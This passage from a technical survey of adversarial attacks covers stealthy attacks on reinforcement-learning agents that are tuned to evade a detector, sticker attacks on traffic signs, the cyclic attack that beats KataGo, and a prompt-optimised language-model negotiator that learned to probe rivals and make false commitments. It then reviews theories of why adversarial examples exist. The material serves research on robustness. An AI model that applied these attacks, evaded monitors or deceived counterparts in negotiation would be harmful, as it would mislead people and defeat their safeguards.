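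Their simplest example has two starting states, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 and need different actions. An ordinary attacker always shows the victim the wrong state. This cuts the victim's return from 1 to 0, but the victim then sees the rarer state two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack after enough episodes. A hidden attacker always shows the wrong state when the true state is the rare one, but only half the time when it is the common one. The victim then sees the rare state in $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{3}$ of episodes, the same as without an attack. Its average return is 1/6, so the hidden attack does five sixths as much damage as the ordinary one. (These returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in the rare state, 1/2 for the right action in the common state and nothing for a wrong action.)

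A perfectly hidden attack requires some randomness in the environment. If the environment always started in the same state and responded to each action in the same way, the attacker could stay hidden only by showing the victim the true state every time. The victim must also not see its rewards while it acts, because a run of unexpectedly low scores would reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

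The researchers tested the attacks on four simulated control tasks, using a detector trained on normal episodes with a 3% false alarm rate. With a large perturbation budget, the detector caught the earlier attacks almost every time but rarely caught the hidden ones. The earlier attacks did more damage when no detector was used, but the hidden attacks did the most when the researchers counted any detected attack as doing no damage. However, the researchers had tuned the limit on detectability to this detector's sensitivity in each task, and a real attacker may not know which detector the victim uses.

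Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a pendulum, and said whether each system behaved like the one in an introductory video. They recognised the earlier attacks accurately but flagged the hidden attacks about as often as normal episodes. With only ten people and short videos, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

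## Attackers who act in the agent's world

Most attacks on agents require the attacker to change the numbers that reach the agent's network, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a trader can send orders to an exchange, and those orders appear in a rival program's data feed, but the trader cannot alter the record of anyone else's orders. Such an attacker can still influence what an agent observes by altering an object in its view or by acting in ways that cause it to make mistakes.

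### Altered objects

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether altered pictures still fool a classifier when photographed. They printed the pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3. With FGSM and a limit of 16 brightness steps per pixel, the network classified 36.4% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 79.8% of unaltered pictures put through the same process. Printing did not weaken this attack, but it weakened subtler ones. An attack that took many small steps towards the least likely label cut the network's accuracy to 1% on the image files but only to 60% on the photographs. Each figure comes from about 100 pictures.

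In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a stop sign. They searched for a pattern that fooled the classifier on average over photographs taken from different distances and angles. They also kept the pattern within the sign and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary tests and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. However, the attackers knew the classifier's weights and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With partly random cropping, the sign received the label they had chosen about 70% of the time.

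Such stickers also reduce the accuracy of newer classifiers whose weights the attacker does not use. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) made stickers for one network and tested them on others. The accuracy of one common network fell from 96.0% on ordinary signs to 50.4% on altered ones, and that of a more recent design fell from 99.5% to 66.9%.

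Cars on the market are harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods of hiding stop signs and speed limit signs from four commercial car models. Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the other 28 had no effect. One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so the attack has to succeed every time the car checks for signs. If each check independently missed the altered sign 90% of the time, the car would miss it on all of 20 checks only 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. As in Pong, the error rate on single images is a poor guide to the outcome.

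*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies an attacker who places one printed patch in a robot's view to steer the robot towards a chosen action whenever the patch is visible.

### How a two-player game becomes a one-player problem

The attacker may also be another player. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one fixed victim by making ordinary moves that cause the victim to blunder. In the version that Gleave and colleagues introduced, the attacker can play against the victim without limit but has no access to the victim's weights.

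In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions, $a_\alpha$ for the attacker and $a_v$ for the victim. Learning to play such a game is difficult when the other player is learning too, because the best response keeps changing. But if the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, a step that Zhang and colleagues later used for attackers who alter observations. The probability that the attacker's action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

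$$p_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v).$$

This leaves a one-player problem. The attacker can learn from the games it plays, using a standard algorithm such as PPO, and doesn't need to know these probabilities. Assuming a fixed victim is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop training it.

For example, suppose the victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An attacker who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. This attacker exploits the victim's weakness but is a bad player, because anyone who always plays scissors will beat it every time. A victim who played each move a third of the time would give the attacker nothing to exploit.

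That balanced policy is an equilibrium strategy, which in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a player at least a certain average result against any opponent. The victim's exploitability is how far its average result falls below that level against the best possible opponent. Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in games too large to solve, but any successful adversarial policy gives a lower bound on it.

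### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Gleave and colleagues attacked robots that other researchers had trained for simulated contests. Each robot observes the positions and speeds of its own joints, the forces on its body and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent plays against earlier versions of its opponent. The attacking agents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They were rewarded only at the end of each game.

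In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker wins 47% of the games, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, wins 86%. The attacker falls to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched.

In the sumo game, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the attacker could not lie down. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. The attacks on two other victims won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents won against them, so the method does not always find a weakness.

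To find out whether the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues "blinded" it by replacing the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They did not retrain either robot. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | about 1% |

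Blinding the runner made it worse against an ordinary opponent, but the blinded runner beat the attacker 99% of the time. The attacker therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, not by getting in its way.

Tests with random and motionless opponents mostly rule out the possibility that the runner falls over at the sight of any unusual opponent. The same is true of the sumo robots, but the result was less clear in the penalty shootout. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and measured how probable it would be in ordinary games. It was least probable against the attacker, but only slightly more probable against an opponent that moved at random. Both opponents therefore put the networks into unfamiliar states, but only the attacker regularly won.

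The attack was much less effective in sumo matches between four-legged "Ant" robots than between two-legged "Humanoid" ones. Gleave and colleagues expected this because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes, 15 for the Ant and 24 for the Humanoid. The comparison can't isolate that cause, since a four-legged body is presumably also harder to knock off balance. When Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against its attacker, the victim learned to resist that attacker but not a newly trained one.

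### A Go program that passes too early

These robots were not exceptionally good at their games, and small changes to their movements could make them fall. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked a much stronger agent, KataGo, the best publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

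KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches a tree of possible continuations, and a setting called "visits" controls how much it searches for each move. Even without search, it plays about as well as a top European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits.

At about the same time, another group attacked KataGo by editing its input. According to Wang and colleagues, that group added two chosen moves to the board, which made KataGo play badly at low search settings. Wang and colleagues object that anyone who could force moves on an opponent would have easier ways to win. Their own attacker can only place stones and pass, as any player can.

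The attacker was a new network that started with random weights and trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. This is a gray-box attack, since the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but has no access to its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so training started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

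The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used for KataGo. It secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the large area that KataGo seems to control. KataGo passes, apparently because it is so far ahead, and the attacker ends the game by passing too. Under the rules in use, KataGo gets no points for an area that still contains the attacker's stones, so the attacker wins with its corner.

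Some people objected that KataGo had behaved sensibly. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were as good as captured and remove them before counting, which would make KataGo the winner. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these computer rules, and that they had switched off its options for more human-like play. After its final move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but under these rules it won only about 1% of the games.

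The passing attack was also easy to stop. It failed once KataGo searched with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

### The cyclic attack

They repeated the attack on the version with the passing rule, and the new attacker found a weakness that has nothing to do with how players count the score. It proceeds in three stages:

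1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones now form a ring.
2. Over a hundred or more moves, the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
3. The attacker captures the whole ring, which is large enough to decide the game.

In a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A Go expert on the team found that KataGo could still have saved its stones late in one such game, with moves that any human player of its usual strength would consider trivial. KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that loop round and connect to themselves. Such groups are rare in normal play.

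The attack also works on KataGo without the passing rule, as the table shows.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, so this weakness was far more expensive to find than the first. Later defences have not removed it, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

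### Amateurs, experts and other programs

Both attackers are poor Go players. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the passing attacker overwhelmingly and won two games against the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The cyclic attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its human opponents' replies as if it were playing KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have made much difference.

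They also ran the cyclic attacker, without further training, against two other programs that play better than any human. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People then used the idea far more successfully than the attacker had. The team's Go expert studied the recorded games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

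The difference probably arises because the attacker had adjusted its moves to KataGo's replies, while a person can adapt the plan to any opponent. This fits the general pattern that adversarial examples transfer well if they exploit a weakness the models share, which here is misjudging the ring.

### A stronger player, an unfamiliar one or an exploiter

Winning 97% of games would normally show that a player is stronger, so Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity, where the results form a cycle. In Go, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a human amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. The researchers also track how much training the attacker needs, because an attacker that won by training longer and becoming better at Go would not have found a specific weakness.

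Results against older versions of KataGo support the same conclusion. As the passing attacker adapted to the latest version, its win rate against a much earlier one fell to about 22%, whereas a stronger player should find the earlier version easier to beat.

Unfamiliar play explains more of the attacks' success in Go than it does for the robots. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that plays random legal moves near the edge of the board. It won 45% of its games as white against KataGo without search, and all its games against the early version. But all the simple programs they tried struggled to beat KataGo when it searched with as few as four visits. So strange play was often enough to beat the network without search, but not the full program that lost to the cyclic attack. The cyclic attack probably also relies on unfamiliar positions, since rings are rare. It differs from the simple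 programs because training found one of the few kinds of unfamiliar position that KataGo still misjudges after a long search.

Non-transitivity is a useful criterion, but it has to be based on win rates over many games, because luck can produce a cycle. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a program that plays better than any human at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. The program varies its openings at random, and with one of them it can lose in two moves, so any beginner who happens to play the right moves will sometimes beat it.

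In some games, strategies also beat one another in cycles. "Always paper" beats "always rock" and loses to "always scissors", but this does not reveal a hidden flaw in anyone's training. The criterion is informative only in games where players can normally be ranked by skill, such as Go.

Looking for a cycle can also miss a real exploiter. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that learns to exploit weak opponents' mistakes while playing almost as well as an equilibrium strategy in a small version of poker. Such a program might not lose to an ordinary player, and then no cycle would appear. So although a cycle is good evidence of a specific weakness, the lack of one is only weak evidence that the victim has no such weakness. Checking the victim's moves for a clear blunder, as the Go expert did, is a more direct test.

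### A comparison with added sentences

The attacks of Gleave and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues strongly resemble those of Jia and Liang on reading systems, though neither group makes the comparison. AddSent adds a grammatical sentence that does not contradict the correct answer, and an adversarial policy makes legal moves. Both inputs are valid, and neither attack needs a limit on the size of the change. For an adversarial policy, the rules of the game already limit what the attacker may do.

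The robot on the ground is the closest match to a distracting sentence added to a paragraph, because a runner that ignored the robot would win. The victim recovers when the runner is blinded to the robot, as it does when the added sentence is deleted. The runner is oversensitive, because its behaviour changes in response to something that should not matter.

The Go attack fits less well, since KataGo can't safely ignore the stones around its ring. Its mistake looks more like overstability, which Jia and Liang gave as the cause of errors in the systems they tested. KataGo seems to treat a ring in danger as a safe group, much as a reading system treats a sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla. People can also understand and reuse both attacks, unlike AddAny's strings of words.

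An adversarial policy responds to each of the victim's moves, whereas Jia and Liang's sentence is fixed before the system reads it. Errors are also harder to identify in Go than in reading comprehension, where each question has a known answer, because the best move is often unknown. Researchers can be sure that a move is a mistake only in positions that an expert or a long search can settle.

### Driving, teamwork and bargaining

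Recent studies have extended the idea beyond two-player contests. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PPO to train the vehicles around a driving agent to make that agent fail. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker that influences a fixed victim only through its own actions. The method uses a language model to design the attacker's rewards and looks for the moments when a wrong action by the victim would do the most harm, much as Lin and colleagues did when choosing which frames of a game to alter.

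Failures are harder to interpret in driving because it is not a zero-sum game. Even a perfect driver can't avoid every car that swerves into its path, so a crash does not prove that the victim made a mistake. *WorldOcc* (2026), a driving simulator with traffic trained to endanger the tested car, partly checks for this by measuring how often the hostile cars left the road or came into conflict with other traffic. The rates stayed close to those of cars programmed to drive aggressively, so the extra danger to the tested car did not come from generally reckless driving.

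The problem is worse when the players are supposed to cooperate, because an attacker can ruin the result by refusing to do its part. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that ordinary adversarial training produced such attackers in a coin-collecting game, and every victim scored zero. Using a method meant to rule out this sabotage, the researchers found a partner in the cooking game Overcooked with which a trained agent scored 4.6, compared with 240 when it played with a copy of itself. A drop that large suggests that the agent had learned to work with only one kind of partner.

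Attacks that control a member of a team should also be compared with random behavior, as in the robot contests. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) notes that a team can fail far more often when just one member acts at random, so the attacker's strategy deserves credit only if it causes more failures than random actions do.

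Bargaining is not zero-sum either, but a bargainer can still make a clear error by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate how to divide 100 units. Each side has a cost of 30 if they reach a deal, and both get nothing if they don't. An even split therefore gives each side a profit of 20, while a share below 30 is a loss. The researchers kept the victim fixed and repeatedly rewrote the attacker's prompt, keeping the versions that earned the most. The attacker learned to probe for information, open with extreme demands and make false commitments, though nobody had told it to.

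Against the six models tested, the attacker's average profit rose from about 21 to between 39 and 65. The attacker's and victim's profits can add up to at most 40, so the five models against which the attacker averaged more than 40 must have lost on average. GPT-OSS-120B was the worst affected. It typically accepted about 5 units against a cost of 30, when it could have refused and lost nothing. GPT-5.2 did best, holding the attacker to an average of 39, but with only 20 games the true average could plausibly be from 25 to 53.

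## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Most explanations of adversarial examples began with a puzzle about images. A network that correctly labels photographs it has never seen must have learned something general, yet for nearly every photograph there is an almost identical image that it mislabels. Some researchers look for the cause in the function the network computes, and others in the training data or in how the network stores information. Few of them considered text or opponents in games.

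### Errors scattered like rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images are extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers. Every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a real number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. If adversarial images were distributed this way, a test set would hardly ever contain one, even though every test image would have one nearby.

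Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It is right for irrational numbers and wrong for rational numbers. It would almost certainly pass any random test, but errors lie arbitrarily close to every number.

The idea of tiny pockets fits the finding that random noise rarely fools a network, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them. Goodfellow and colleagues also found evidence against it. They moved a handwritten 4 progressively further along the FGSM direction, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of distances instead of coming and going. They plotted only one digit, but FGSM's high success rates are also evidence against pockets, since a single step of fixed size would rarely land in one. Pockets can't easily explain transfer, because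 there is no reason for separately trained networks to have them in the same places.

### Changes that grow from layer to layer

Szegedy's group also calculated how much a network could magnify a small change. The Lipschitz constant $L_k$ of layer $k$ is the largest factor by which that layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of a network with $K$ layers, a perturbation $r$ changes it by at most

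$$\|\phi(x+r)-\phi(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|, \qquad L = L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K.$$

Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and set negative results to zero. The factor for such a layer is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any direction. For the eight layers of AlexNet that have weights, Szegedy and colleagues give bounds whose product is

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 790{,}000.$$

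This leaves out the normalisation layers, which have factors of their own.

Such a large upper bound does not prove that some small change has a large effect. The total stretch reaches the bound only if the change leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each can stretch a change tenfold, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every change as it was.

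A small bound $L$, however, would guarantee that small perturbations cannot change the label. If the correct label's score leads by $m$, the label is safe from any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. With a lead of 10 and $L=1$, the network would withstand any perturbation of length 7. With $L=790{,}000$, the guarantee covers only lengths below about 0.000009, far less than one brightness step in a single pixel. The bound has to be small relative to the lead, because shrinking the last layer's weights reduces both by the same factor and leaves every label unchanged.

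The group proposed penalising large bounds during training. They acknowledge that the analysis doesn't explain why the same images fool different networks.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, rather than too irregular. In their account, linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions, because thousands of tiny changes add up when each has the sign of the corresponding weight, as in FGSM. They added that designers make networks nearly linear on purpose, because such networks are easier to train.

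If so, a less linear model should respond differently. They tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. With $\epsilon=0.25$, FGSM made it mislabel 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those labels was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network. They also fed both networks images of random noise. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98% of these images, and the RBF network did so for none. The comparison is not entirely fair, since RBF networks generalise poorly, and the group could not train deeper versions that both resisted attacks and fitted the training data.

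The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If every network trained on a task resembles the linear classifier for that task, different networks should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and an RBF network agreed in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. If the errors were quirks of single networks, averaging should remove them, but an attack on twelve networks combined still caused a 91.1% error rate.

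Tanay and Griffin object that the calculation considers only the perturbation. In a larger image, the perturbation has a larger effect, but the original image also has a larger score, and the ratio between them can stay the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. They needed an average change of about 0.16 per pixel to fool either classifier on 99% of the digits, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels. The test is convincing for enlarged pictures, but most of the new pixels repeat their neighbours, so images with more independent detail might behave differently.

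They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples, by constructing a task on which a linear classifier has none. Every image is half random noise, and the other half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker can change its answer only by turning the black half white or the white half black, which also changes the correct answer.

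### A boundary that tilts towards the data

One explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that slice, but ordinary training examples hardly constrain the boundary outside it.

Suppose an image consisted of two numbers. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first number is always right, and an attacker has to change that number by 1 to fool it. Another classifier adds 100 times the second number to the first and uses the sign of the total. It is also right on every real image, because the second number contributes at most 0.1 to the total, but an attacker can fool it by changing the second number by about 0.01. Its boundary is tilted along a direction in which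 real images hardly vary, so it passes close to all of them.

Tanay and Griffin calculated how little such tilting can affect accuracy. If the data vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another, turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. They also found that linear classifiers tilt this way when they overfit, and that a suitable penalty on large weights prevents the strongest adversarial examples. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so the explanation is plausible for deep networks but less well tested. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training a network on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

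The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes another possible reason for boundaries that lie too close to the data. Once the network labels a training image correctly, that image may stop influencing the boundary and can therefore remain close to it.

### One step is not enough for a chosen phrase

Carlini and Wagner tested the linear account on speech recognition. If a recogniser were close to linear, one large step along the gradient should be enough to make it output a chosen phrase. They compared two straight paths from the same recording, one in the FGSM direction and the other towards an adversarial recording they had already found by a long search. The loss for the target phrase at first fell faster along the FGSM path, but it soon levelled off, and the recogniser never output the phrase. They attribute this to the conversion of sound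 into frequencies and to the many repeated steps of the recurrent network, both of which are strongly nonlinear.

A single step could cause untargeted errors in audio, although longer searches did so with less distortion. The researchers tentatively conclude that linearity does not hold for audio. This may overstate the difference from images, because one-step attacks on photographs also nearly always failed when the target was a random label. In both cases, following the slope at the starting point seems to be enough to cause some error, but not to produce a particular output.

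### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, place the cause in the data. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

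$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

One explanation is that training encourages a classifier to use any feature that predicts the label, including faint patterns that people don't notice and that small changes can reverse. An attack reverses these normally helpful features. On this view, attacks transfer between networks because different networks learn the same fragile features from similar data.

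To test this, the group trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training image slightly until this classifier gave it another label. In one version of the experiment, the new label was always the next on the list, so every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
3. They trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels. To a person, the pictures still showed birds labelled "cat".
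4. They tested the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new network labelled 43.7% of ordinary images correctly, according to the group's results as cited in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations had contained nothing useful, the network should have learned to call birds cats. It must instead have learned from them the features that classifiers use to recognise real cats.

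In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A new network trained normally on these images was also fairly hard to fool. When they built the images using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggests that the perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features. When the first experiment uses random labels, these traces can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. The objection is weaker when every label moves to the next class in the list, because the robust features of the original bird counteract any traces of a cat.

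Nakkiran shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right label. These attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these examples, the new network labelled only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD. It gave 75.9% of the ordinary images the shifted label, such as "cat" for a bird.

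He also built a task with no fragile features, in which a network has to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he mislabelled 10% of the training images and trained a large network until it had memorised them, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. Stopping the training early left the network robust, so the cause here was overfitting.

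Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause. They added that the perturbations from which networks learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and shared features. That seems right, and it narrows the claim, because fragile features explain attacks that work across networks better than they explain the errors of a single network.

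### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with a few hundred neurons may have to represent thousands of features, such as "fur" or "wheel". It can do this by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has activity $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

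$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. Few features are active at once in ordinary images, so the interference stays small. But if 200 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05 and an attacker raises each by 0.1, they add $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1$ to "dog". The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, with features in place of pixels.

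Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often led the networks to store more of them and generally made the networks easier to fool. However, networks that arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions were unusually robust. Training on attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could neither control nor directly measure superposition. They found only that a tool for separating overlapping features worked better on networks trained to resist attacks, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks.

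*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this result to fragile features. Elimadi gave a similar small network 30 strong features and 70 that were 30 times weaker, which he defined as the non-robust ones. Training on adversarial examples made the network drop exactly those 70. Because he set both the strengths and the labels himself, the result provides little evidence about the fragile patterns in photographs.

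Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks from the overlap between features. In an artificial task, the predicted perturbations and those found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough room to keep its features separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as patterns in the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

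The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 network to represent ten classes in two dimensions, overlap between the classes correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on the other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. It rose again in networks without such a bottleneck when a strong penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions they used. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

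Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found results that conflict with a simple version of the theory. If superposition caused the weakness, training on attacks should always reduce superposition. In their tests, such training reduced the number of features by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but as much as doubled it on two-class tasks. Wide networks also tended to gain features while becoming more robust. This study and the one on ResNet18 both rely on indirect measures of superposition, which may partly explain the disagreement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the formula for an attack through interference does not by itself show that superposition causes the weakness.

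### Text, opponents and large changes

The pockets, the Lipschitz bound and the tilted boundary all concern wrong answers a short distance from right ones. They do not explain AddSent, which adds a whole sentence, or an opponent who lies down. A small Lipschitz bound would not help an overstable reading model either, because it limits how strongly the output can respond to a change, and a model that confuses Tadakatsu with Tesla responds too weakly.

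The linear account could also help explain why strange inputs, such as AddAny's strings of words, produce confident errors. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that linear models give their most extreme outputs far from the training data, as the test with random noise showed. The account does not predict which grammatical sentence will mislead a reading comprehension model, or which moves will beat a Go program.

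The fragile-features explanation extends best beyond images, provided that $\Delta(x)` may contain more than small changes. In SQuAD, words shared with the question usually do mark the answer, so training rewards a system for relying on them, and an added sentence containing such words can mislead it. But people understand this cue, unlike the faint patterns in images, and the mislabelling experiment tested only images. Superposition could in principle occur in any neural network, including one that reads text or plays Go, but the experiments described here used artificial data and image classifiers.

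Theories of neural networks cannot explain why some agents fail. For example, Zhang and colleagues led an agent into traps on a small grid, and that agent used a table instead of a neural network.

### What self-play adds

Self-play is another possible cause of weaknesses in game-playing agents. Unlike a classifier, which trains on a fixed set of images, an agent in self-play sees only the positions that it and its earlier versions create. In Go, for example, if none of these versions ever tries to surround a ring of stones, misjudging the ring never loses a game, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Playing more games may not help, because both sides share the weakness.

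This explanation fits the cyclic attack on KataGo well, since rings are rare in normal play. The type of network seems to matter less, because Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a Go program built on a vision transformer. But the evidence is indirect, and training on a fixed collection of human games could also leave errors in rare positions uncorrected.

Self-play only partly explains the falling robots. It accounts for their lack of experience with an opponent on the ground, but random and motionless opponents were also unfamiliar and rarely won. The attacker had to find particular poses that disrupted the runner's network, which is more like searching for a harmful direction in an image. The weaker attack on Ant robots is consistent with the linear account, though other explanations are possible.

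## Training models and agents against attacks

Training corrects only the mistakes that a model makes on its training data, so the obvious remedy is to train the model on attacks made against it. This is called adversarial training. It usually works against the attacks used in training, but it is much harder to tell how well it protects against other attacks.

### Robust against which attacks

A model is robust only relative to a set of attacks. For an image classifier $f$, the set usually contains every perturbation $\delta$ within a budget $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly whichever of these perturbations the attacker picks:

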